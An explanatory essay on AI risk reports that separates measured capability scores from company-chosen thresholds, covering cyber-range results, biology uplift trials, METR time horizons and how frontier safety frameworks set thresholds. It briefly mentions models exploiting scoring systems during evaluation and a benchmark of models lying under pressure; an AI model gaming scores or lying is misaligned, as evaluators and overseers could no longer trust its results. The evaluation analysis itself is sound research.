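# Separating measured quantities from policy-chosen thresholds in AI risk reporting

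## Measurements, thresholds and decision rules in AI risk reports

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. They publish the results in AI risk reports, which usually end with a verdict on whether the company may release the model or must first protect it better. To reach the verdict, the company compares a test result with a threshold. A threshold is a value or description that somebody chose in advance, and passing it is supposed to trigger some action.

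An invented sentence shows the usual form: "The model scored 40%, below our threshold of 50%, so it is safe to release." Real reports come close to it. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* quotes, Google wrote that the model's performance had "passed our early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. The invented sentence reads like a single finding, but it packs together four statements:

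1. Measurement: the model completed 40 of 100 cyberattack tasks under certain test conditions.
2. Inference: a model with that score would add little to the harm that real attackers do.
3. Threshold: the company will tolerate whatever danger goes with scores up to 50%, and no more.
4. Decision rule: a model that scores below the line may go out, and one score on one test is enough to establish that it is below.

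### What each statement needs

A measured quantity is a test result together with its uncertainty and test conditions. The evaluators who ran the test are responsible for the result and support it with records of the tasks, the scoring, the tools the model had and the size of the uncertainty. For example, a score of 40% on 100 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50% from chance alone. The evaluators can get the result wrong by marking failures as successes, or by prompting the model so badly that it performs below its ability. Another team can find these errors by repeating the test.

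Measurement involves judgement. Evaluators decide how much computing power the model may use, how many attempts it gets and which success rate to report; these are measurement conventions. Someone also decides which harms to test for. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes risk measurement in safety engineering as starting there, by translating value-laden ideas such as harm into things one can observe, and bringing in probability only afterwards. But once the evaluators have stated their conventions, whether the model completed 40 tasks is a question of fact.

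The inference from the test to the world is much shakier, and the invented sentence skips over it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of cyberattack as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm of a success. A test score bears mainly on P, and only loosely. Their main evidence of capability comes from a simulated corporate network on which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack. They regard it as the best public proxy available, not as a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed. The scale of existing harm has to come from crime data, which are poor. The estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage that they use is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas victims reported $16.6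 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. The manner of release matters too, since anyone who can download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can also strip out its safeguards. A risk modeller can therefore be badly wrong about the danger while the evaluators are exactly right about the score.

The inference also needs a baseline against which to compare the model's effect. Suppose that 10 of 100 novices complete a hacking exercise with ordinary internet access and no AI, 18 complete it with last year's model and 20 with the new one. The new model's uplift, meaning how much better people do with it than at the baseline, is 10 percentage points if the baseline is internet access alone and 2 points if it is last year's model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that developers use different baselines, including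 their own previous models and their competitors' models. They warn that a baseline that rises with each release can hide steady growth in total risk.

Experiments alone cannot determine the 50% threshold. They can show what sort of harm goes with what sort of score, but how much harm to accept depends on who would bear it, what they would get in return and who is entitled to decide for them. A threshold therefore needs reasons and a mandate as well as evidence. The people who set it can go wrong by relying on a false picture of the risk, giving too little weight to other people's interests or deciding something that was not theirs to decide. Repeating the test will not reveal any of these errors. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

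AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, and few experts like this arrangement. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that companies alone should set thresholds averaged −1.43, the lowest rating of all. Having governments alone set them averaged −0.42, and having panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people do so averaged 1.08. These are opinions from late 2024, largely from one network of policy experts. They don't establish where a threshold should be, but they suggest that a company's word alone carries little authority.

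The decision rule states what follows when a model crosses a threshold, and how much evidence counts as crossing it. Crossing may affect whether the model is released, or oblige a company to add safeguards, run more tests, notify a regulator or stop development. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies used thresholds to trigger a halt and others used them to trigger successively stronger protections. Whoever is accountable for the outcome, typically a company's leadership or a regulator, has to adopt the rule. They can get it wrong by letting one test stand for all the ways a model might do damage, as the word "safe" does in the invented sentence. Experts are also divided on decision rules. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that a company should look harder at a system that exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49. Respondents on average neither agreed nor disagreed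 (0.00) with a strict rule such as a ban on deployment, mainly because they thought current risk estimates were too unreliable to support one.

A committee of the US National Research Council proposed a similar separation in 1983, between risk assessment and risk management. The international standards that Ziosi and colleagues review also separate risk analysis, which gathers evidence about likelihood and consequences, from risk evaluation, which compares that evidence with criteria. In those standards, the organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage, before the analysis. This order matters because a company that chooses a 50% threshold after seeing the 40% result already knows that its model will pass.

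### Moving the line

If the company sets its threshold at 35% instead, the sentence becomes "The model scored 40%, above our threshold of 35%, so it is not safe to release." The same model still completed 40 of the same tasks. The verdict changed only because the company changed the threshold.

The company could have lowered its threshold for different good reasons. It may have become less willing to accept the same danger. It may have learned from a new study that models scoring 35% already give attackers real help, and so now infer more danger from the same score. Or it may still think that serious danger begins at 50% but want to act early in case the test understated the model's ability. This deliberate gap, here 15 points, is a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires one, though Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' thresholds often lack it. A reader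 who sees only "our threshold is 35%" cannot tell which reason applied without threshold provenance, a record of who chose the threshold, when, why, and how it has changed since.

Two companies could publish different verdicts without disagreeing about any test result. Anterola and colleagues note that a single level of hacking ability could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold, which describes what a model can do, but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on additional expected harm.

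### Kinds of threshold

Four kinds are in use, and they differ in what somebody has to find out before declaring one crossed.

| Kind | What it limits | Example | What one must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | 10^25 operations, in the EU AI Act | The size of the training run |
| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon | The model's abilities, from tests and trials |
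| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | In US aviation, one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours | An estimate of real-world harm |
| Red line | Capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Self-copying without explicit human approval | The model's abilities |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to check but the least informative about danger. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed (1.20) that nobody should use one alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. Risk thresholds address harm directly but are the hardest to check, and the same experts saw the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk as a serious obstacle (1.23).

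Most companies have settled on capability thresholds, which fall in between. A capability threshold is usually described in words, so a company also needs a test score that it treats as a sign that the model may fit the description. The 50% in the invented sentence would be such a score. The company has to choose both which ability is too dangerous to release without safeguards and which score to take as evidence of that ability, and either choice could be sound while the other is not.

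Labels vary across documents, so it is safer to classify a line by what it limits than by its name. Schuett and colleagues include "adequate mitigations" in their definition of a capability threshold, and add that others use the term for capabilities alone, which is the simpler usage and the one in the table. Meta defines its "risk thresholds" by the uplift a model provides, with no probability attached. "Red line" is an even looser term. When Beth Barnes, the founder of the model-testing organisation METR, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024, she used it for points where development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation", which is close to what others call a capability threshold.

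### The documents and the Seoul commitments

The four statements seldom appear together. Thresholds and decision rules belong in a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to safeguards. Measurements and verdicts appear in a system card, the report of test results and safety judgements that a company publishes with a model. A periodic risk report comes out on a schedule instead of at a launch, and covers the risk from a company's models at that date. To check a verdict, an outsider generally has to compare the card with the framework and work out the inference, which may not be fully justified in either document.

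METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first of these policies to September 2023. The idea spread quickly after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to check whether their models had breached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

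The wording fits the four-part analysis rather well, because "deemed" implies that someone has to make a judgment. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, to take input from trusted actors such as their home governments, and to give examples of intolerable situations. However, the commitments were voluntary, and each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model.

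By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds. The promised explanations of those thresholds have been limited. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and Anterola and colleagues judge that companies generally set theirs ad hoc and with limited justification. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded twelve frameworks, concluded that their commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

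Lawmakers have since built on these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York copied these framework requirements, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has such a law too. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the Californian approach as leaving companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify what they claim. Companies therefore still choose the thresholds that officials can hold them to.

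### Two opposite mistakes

When a report doesn't clearly separate a measured score from the threshold it is compared with, some readers will assume that the threshold was measured too. They see "below the threshold" and suppose that scientists found that danger begins at 50%, much as they found that water boils at 100°C. The threshold seems as precise as the score, though it may rest on a few people's judgement of what was tolerable or practical. These readers are then unlikely to ask who chose it, and if the company later raises it to 60%, the change looks to them like scientific progress.

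Other readers make the opposite mistake and reject the whole report because they suspect the company chose a convenient threshold. The suspicion is reasonable. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that conflicts of interest can affect the setting of thresholds drew the second-highest agreement (1.54). But a self-serving threshold does not make the 40% score false. Doubting the score requires a separate reason, such as a test that gave the model too little time or poor tools. If the score is sound, a critic who thinks the threshold should be 35% can use the company's own measurement to argue against the release.

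## How to report what was measured

A critic can use a company's measurement to challenge its verdict only if the company has described the measurement properly. Besides a result such as "The model completed 20% of attacks", a reader needs to know the number of successes and trials, the uncertainty interval, the computing budget, the tools and prompts the evaluators used, whether the model's safeguards were off, and what the test is supposed to represent.

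One example is The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that Anterola and colleagues used as evidence of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built it. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that they would take people about 20 hours. In Anterola and colleagues' July 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, and four earlier models in none. These results date from spring 2026 or earlier. In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's newest models had compromised its hardest simulated network in every completed run.

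### Successes, trials and intervals

The table gives success probabilities of about 0.20 for GPT-5.5 and 0.60 for Mythos Preview, which are the observed shares of 2 and 6 successes in 10 runs. Ten runs are few, and another ten with GPT-5.5 could easily have produced one success or four. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval shows which true completion rates fit the observed count reasonably well. For 2 successes in 10, the interval is 3% to 56%. The lower end is the rate at which two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. For 6 in 10, the interval is 26% to 88%.

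The two intervals overlap a lot. If both models had the same true rate, a gap at least this large would occur about 17% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). So the completion counts alone are fairly weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better attacker.

When a model never succeeds, the calculation is short. The upper end of the interval is the rate p at which n failures in a row would occur 2.5% of the time:

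(1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With n = 10, p is about 31%. The table nevertheless lists a success probability of "<0.05" for models with 0 completions in 10 or 15 runs, which does not follow from the trials alone. A model with a true rate of 5% would fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and one with a rate of 20% would do so about 11% of the time. AISI would have needed 72 straight failures to bring the upper end below 5%. The true rates may well have been under 5%, since Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 16 of the 32 steps on average, but that is a judgement based on other evidence, and a report should present it as one. This matters because Anterola and colleagues propose to treat any full completion as a threshold, and a model with a 20% rate would show no completions in ten runs about one time in nine.

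Counts also need care. The 0 of 15 for Claude Opus 4.5 appears next to an average number of steps at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Opus 4.5 had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 up to 100 million. Five failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 52%.

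AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, meaning versions saved at different points in its development. The earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues use the newer count, but the average of 22 steps they give with it matches AISI's figure for the earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5.5, they take 2 of 10 from OpenAI's system card, whereas AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 3 of 10. Chance could easily explain a difference of one run, but a report should still give the date and the exact version of the model so that readers know which result they are looking at.

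Separating the runs by budget and checkpoint gives a less tidy but more honest table:

| Model | Full completions | Token limit per run | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 10 | 10 million | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 15 | 10 million | 0% to 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 100 million | 0% to 52% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 10 | 10 million | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0 of 5 | 100 million | 0% to 52% |
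| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 100 million | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5 (system card) | 2 of 10 | 100 million | 3% to 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 100 million | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 100 million | 26% to 88% |

Even these intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same network, not the variation between networks. On AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, the newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, half as often as on The Last Ones.

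### Computing budget and test setup

Evaluators usually cap the tokens that a model may use in a run. When the model hits the cap, the run ends and counts as a failure, however close the model was to finishing. The completion rate is therefore a function of the budget:

completion rate at t tokens = runs that succeeded within t tokens ÷ all runs

A run that has succeeded stays a success, so for a given set of runs this rate cannot fall as t grows. A success at 10 million tokens is good evidence of ability, but a failure may only mean that the model ran out of budget partway through a long chain of steps. That model might succeed often, or never, at 100 million. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on The Last Ones between the two budgets, with no sign of levelling off.

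The effect of the token budget varies a lot from test to test and is hard to predict. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven tests with much larger budgets than usual in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on a set of hard mathematics problems by an average of 11.7 percentage points, while going from 16,000 to 10 million raised scores on a set of medical questions by only about 0.3 points. All ten models tested on AISI's hacking exercises were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, and three of five were still improving at 100 million on The Last Ones.

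Newer models also tended to reach higher scores with large budgets. A company that tests every release with the same small budget may therefore understate its newest model the most, and that is presumably the model it is deciding whether to release. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against computing budget and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. They add that the high end of the curve indicates what a well-funded attacker could do, and the low end what someone with little money could do. An evaluator who tests at only one budget is therefore in effect considering only one kind of attacker.

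A low token cap can be reasonable for tracking a trend over time. In a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI could no longer estimate the length of task at which they start to fail. But AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do, so results obtained under it are a poor basis for declaring a model safely below a threshold.

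The number of attempts and the feedback after each one can matter as much as the number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run and gave credit if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised scores by 9.3 points over the first answer when the models got no feedback, and by 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was correct. "Solved" can therefore mean that a model's only answer was right, or that one of several answers was right and the model was told so. The second meaning may be realistic for a hacker, who can often see whether an attack has worked, but unrealistic for someone asking a question they cannot check.

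Evaluators also have to get the model to show what it can do, which they call elicitation. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's routine, which is a reasonable one to copy. METR's staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose the software that connects the model to its tools and to fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. Afterwards they check whether it had enough tokens and whether it earned any scores by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task.

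A report should state on a separate line whether safeguards were on during testing. If they were, a refusal may count as a failure, so the score describes the protected product. A score measured with safeguards off is closer to the model's underlying ability, which is what a capability threshold normally refers to. Both measurements are legitimate, but a company cannot use a score measured with safeguards on as evidence about the model's underlying ability.

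A proper report of the newer Mythos checkpoint's result would start something like this: "The model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs (exact 95% interval 26% to 88%), with up to 100 million tokens per run, initial access to the network already granted and no active defenders." The author would then add the agent software, the prompts and the state of the safeguards. The full statement is long because each detail could change a reader's conclusion.

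### The success rate behind a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the time at which that chance is 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model itself may work much faster or slower.

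The choice between 50% and 80% is a measurement convention with large effects. In simplified form the fitted curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of H × 4^(−1/b). Suppose H is 4 hours. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is 1 hour, and if b is 0.6 it is about 24 minutes. A company with a threshold of "two-hour tasks" could put this model on either side of the line without changing a single test result.

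The relevant success rate depends on the danger in question. Someone who can try again after each failure may not need 80%, while someone who hands over work without checking it needs a much higher rate. But retrying helps only on some tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help only with that last group. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

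After METR's November 2026 update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The headline does not give a success rate, which a reader would need before comparing the one-week figure with any threshold.

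Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite behind that estimate had few long tasks for the model to fail. METR (2026) had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimated times for the rest. By May, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

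The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for thresholds set in hours, because they depend on the level.

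The same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

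### Significance in uplift trials

Trials that measure uplift use another convention, the significance test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on laboratory biology. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group had the internet without AI, and the other had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

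The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The p-value is 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore report no significant difference.

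The interval includes a cut of three quarters in the completion rate, no change, and an increase of two and a half times, so it would be a mistake to read this result as "no effect". If a company's threshold were "doubles a novice's chance of success", this result could not show whether the models met it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but fewer people finished. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The number of participants alone is therefore a poor guide to a trial's power. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial on hacking with 157 people, but that trial's power also depends on how many of them can do the tasks without AI.

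Other results from the laboratory trial suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect was positive. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

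The cell-culture task shows how much a conclusion can depend on the customary cut-off of p = 0.05. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), so the difference was not significant. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The first comparison is safer because the second excludes people who dropped out, possibly for reasons connected with the group they were in. But a p-value just above 0.05 does not show that AI has no effect on cell culture. A risk report should give the estimate and the interval, and say how small an effect the trial could have detected.

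### What the score stands for

Construct validity, a term from the social sciences, is how well a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, applies the idea to the first version of Anthropic's framework. Nobody can observe "catastrophic risk" directly, so the company infers a model's safety level from test scores and the results of red-teaming, in which people try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. Kasirzadeh distinguishes the reliability of this inference (would other evaluators assign the same level?) from its validity (does the level reflect the actual risk?). More runs improve reliability but not validity.

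Kasirzadeh gives several reasons to doubt validity. Red-teamers may be less inventive than real attackers. People can improve a model after release by connecting it to new tools. A framework that assesses models one at a time may miss what an attacker could do with several models that are each below the threshold.

In biology, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting by 2025, yet in the trial by Hong and colleagues they gave novices no clear advantage in completing laboratory tasks. One explanation is that experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the skill is also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have underused the models, since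 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis.

The trial is also only a proxy, though a closer one. Real projects would be harder because they require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which participants did not have to do. But the models date from mid-2025, and a determined person might use them more skilfully than the participants did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, so a company could not rely on those results to clear a model from late 2026.

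Time horizons have a similar weakness, because METR built its suite from self-contained tasks that a computer can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark figures by converting scores on a general capability index into METR-style horizons, so the conversion may explain some of the gap, though only a very bad conversion could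 explain all of it. Fithian suggests publishing each horizon with diagnostic plots, so that readers can judge whether the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard AI systems find it.

AISI lists the main ways The Last Ones differs from a real attack: the network has no active defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network. These differences make the test easier than breaking into a well-defended company, though the token limit makes it harder. AISI rightly concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that future assessments will probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack, even though such tests cost more and their results depend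 on the defenders' skill.

Failures need the same scrutiny as successes. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI could infer little about its skill with industrial equipment. By May, a newer checkpoint had completed the whole attack.

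## Where AI companies' thresholds come from

Even a carefully reported score supports a verdict only by way of a threshold, and in AI the company that built the model has usually written the threshold as well. Anyone who wants to know what "below our threshold" means can trace it with five questions:

1. What is the exact wording?
2. Who adopted it?
3. What reason did they give?
4. Against which baseline do they judge the model?
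5. Who may change it?

Most of the information about where companies' thresholds come from is in their frontier safety frameworks, scattered across tables, footnotes and changelogs. The version matters because a framework can change often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, its ninth version in under three years and its fifth that year. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

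### What the words leave open

Most thresholds mix words that an evaluator could test with words that depend on somebody's judgement.

| Threshold | Wording | What an evaluator could measure | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Automates operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Whether the model completes an attack unaided | How well defended the target must be |
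| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Working exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many exploits work, and how much human help they took | How many is "many", and which systems are critical |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Success with and without the model | How much help is significant |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift on attack tasks | The baseline, and how much harm is severe |
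| Meta, critical | Would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whether people can carry out the steps with and without the model | Which scenarios count, and which alternatives |
| xAI, misuse | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The share answered | Which queries to ask, and why 1 in 20 |

OpenAI's High cyber threshold covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Suppose a model takes over The Last Ones, a simulated network that AISI built. The test shows that the model succeeded, but the network has no active defenders, and even after more runs, two careful people could disagree about whether it is "reasonably hardened".

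Small words in a threshold can matter as much as obviously vague ones. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects that it requires "automating", because AI might greatly strengthen human hackers well before it replaces them. But OpenAI put "including" before its two examples of automation, so a model that removed bottlenecks in some other way might also qualify. OpenAI's decision-makers can adopt either reading, since the wording allows both.

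A model could also meet the Critical cyber threshold in two ways. With suitable tools, it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) of every severity in many hardened systems, without human intervention. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal. The critique calls this threshold extremely high. Evaluators can count exploits and check that they work, but "many" could mean five systems or five hundred, and an expert has to decide whether an attack strategy is new.

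Both levels depend on OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which covers the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI does not specify whether the damage must come from one event or over what period to add it up. This makes a large difference for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime already does about $500 billion of damage a year. A model that increased this by 40% would add $200 billion a year, even if no single attack was catastrophic. OpenAI's description of the High cyber risk concerns the volume of existing attacks, which suggests that such a total should count. But OpenAI also says that it tracks only harms that people feel immediately or that nobody can feasibly remedy, which suggests something more like a single disaster.

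The definition also lacks a probability. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, without saying how small the risk must be. A company could call the risk of a disaster that would kill 5,000 people sufficiently minimised at a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or at 1 in 10,000. The first means 50 expected deaths a year, and the second means one expected death every two years.

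Google DeepMind's wording refers to probability through the word "expected". To apply it literally, the company would need an estimate of expected harm like that of Anterola and colleagues, with similarly weak inputs. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests with alert thresholds set below the critical level. When Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, the company was warning that a later version might soon reach the critical level, not that this one had. The alert provides a safety margin, so readers of a Google report have to check whether a model has passed the alert threshold or the critical level.

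xAI has gone furthest towards plain numbers. In its August 2025 framework it required models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the questions could check these pass marks, but an exact number can be as arbitrary as a vague word. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and nothing in the benchmark makes 50% the point at which lying becomes dangerous. The misuse mark also applies to the model with its safeguards on, so it does not measure underlying ability.

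Companies can make a verbal threshold much easier to apply without turning it into a score. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover models that could replace the scarce experts a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes specify that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. These details are still choices, but outsiders can see and dispute them. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no such footnotes explaining the phrase "significantly help".

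### Who decides

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the thresholds, reviews test results and recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group also reviews changes to the framework and makes a recommendation to Leadership, which decides.

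Anthropic's board has more power over amendments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. But the chief executive and the officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead, and they normally inform the board and the Trust afterwards. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, so one employee helps to propose, interpret and apply the thresholds.

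Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and redacts information that outside researchers would need. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers may publish their disagreements, but they cannot move a threshold or overturn a decision. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself determined in November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold.

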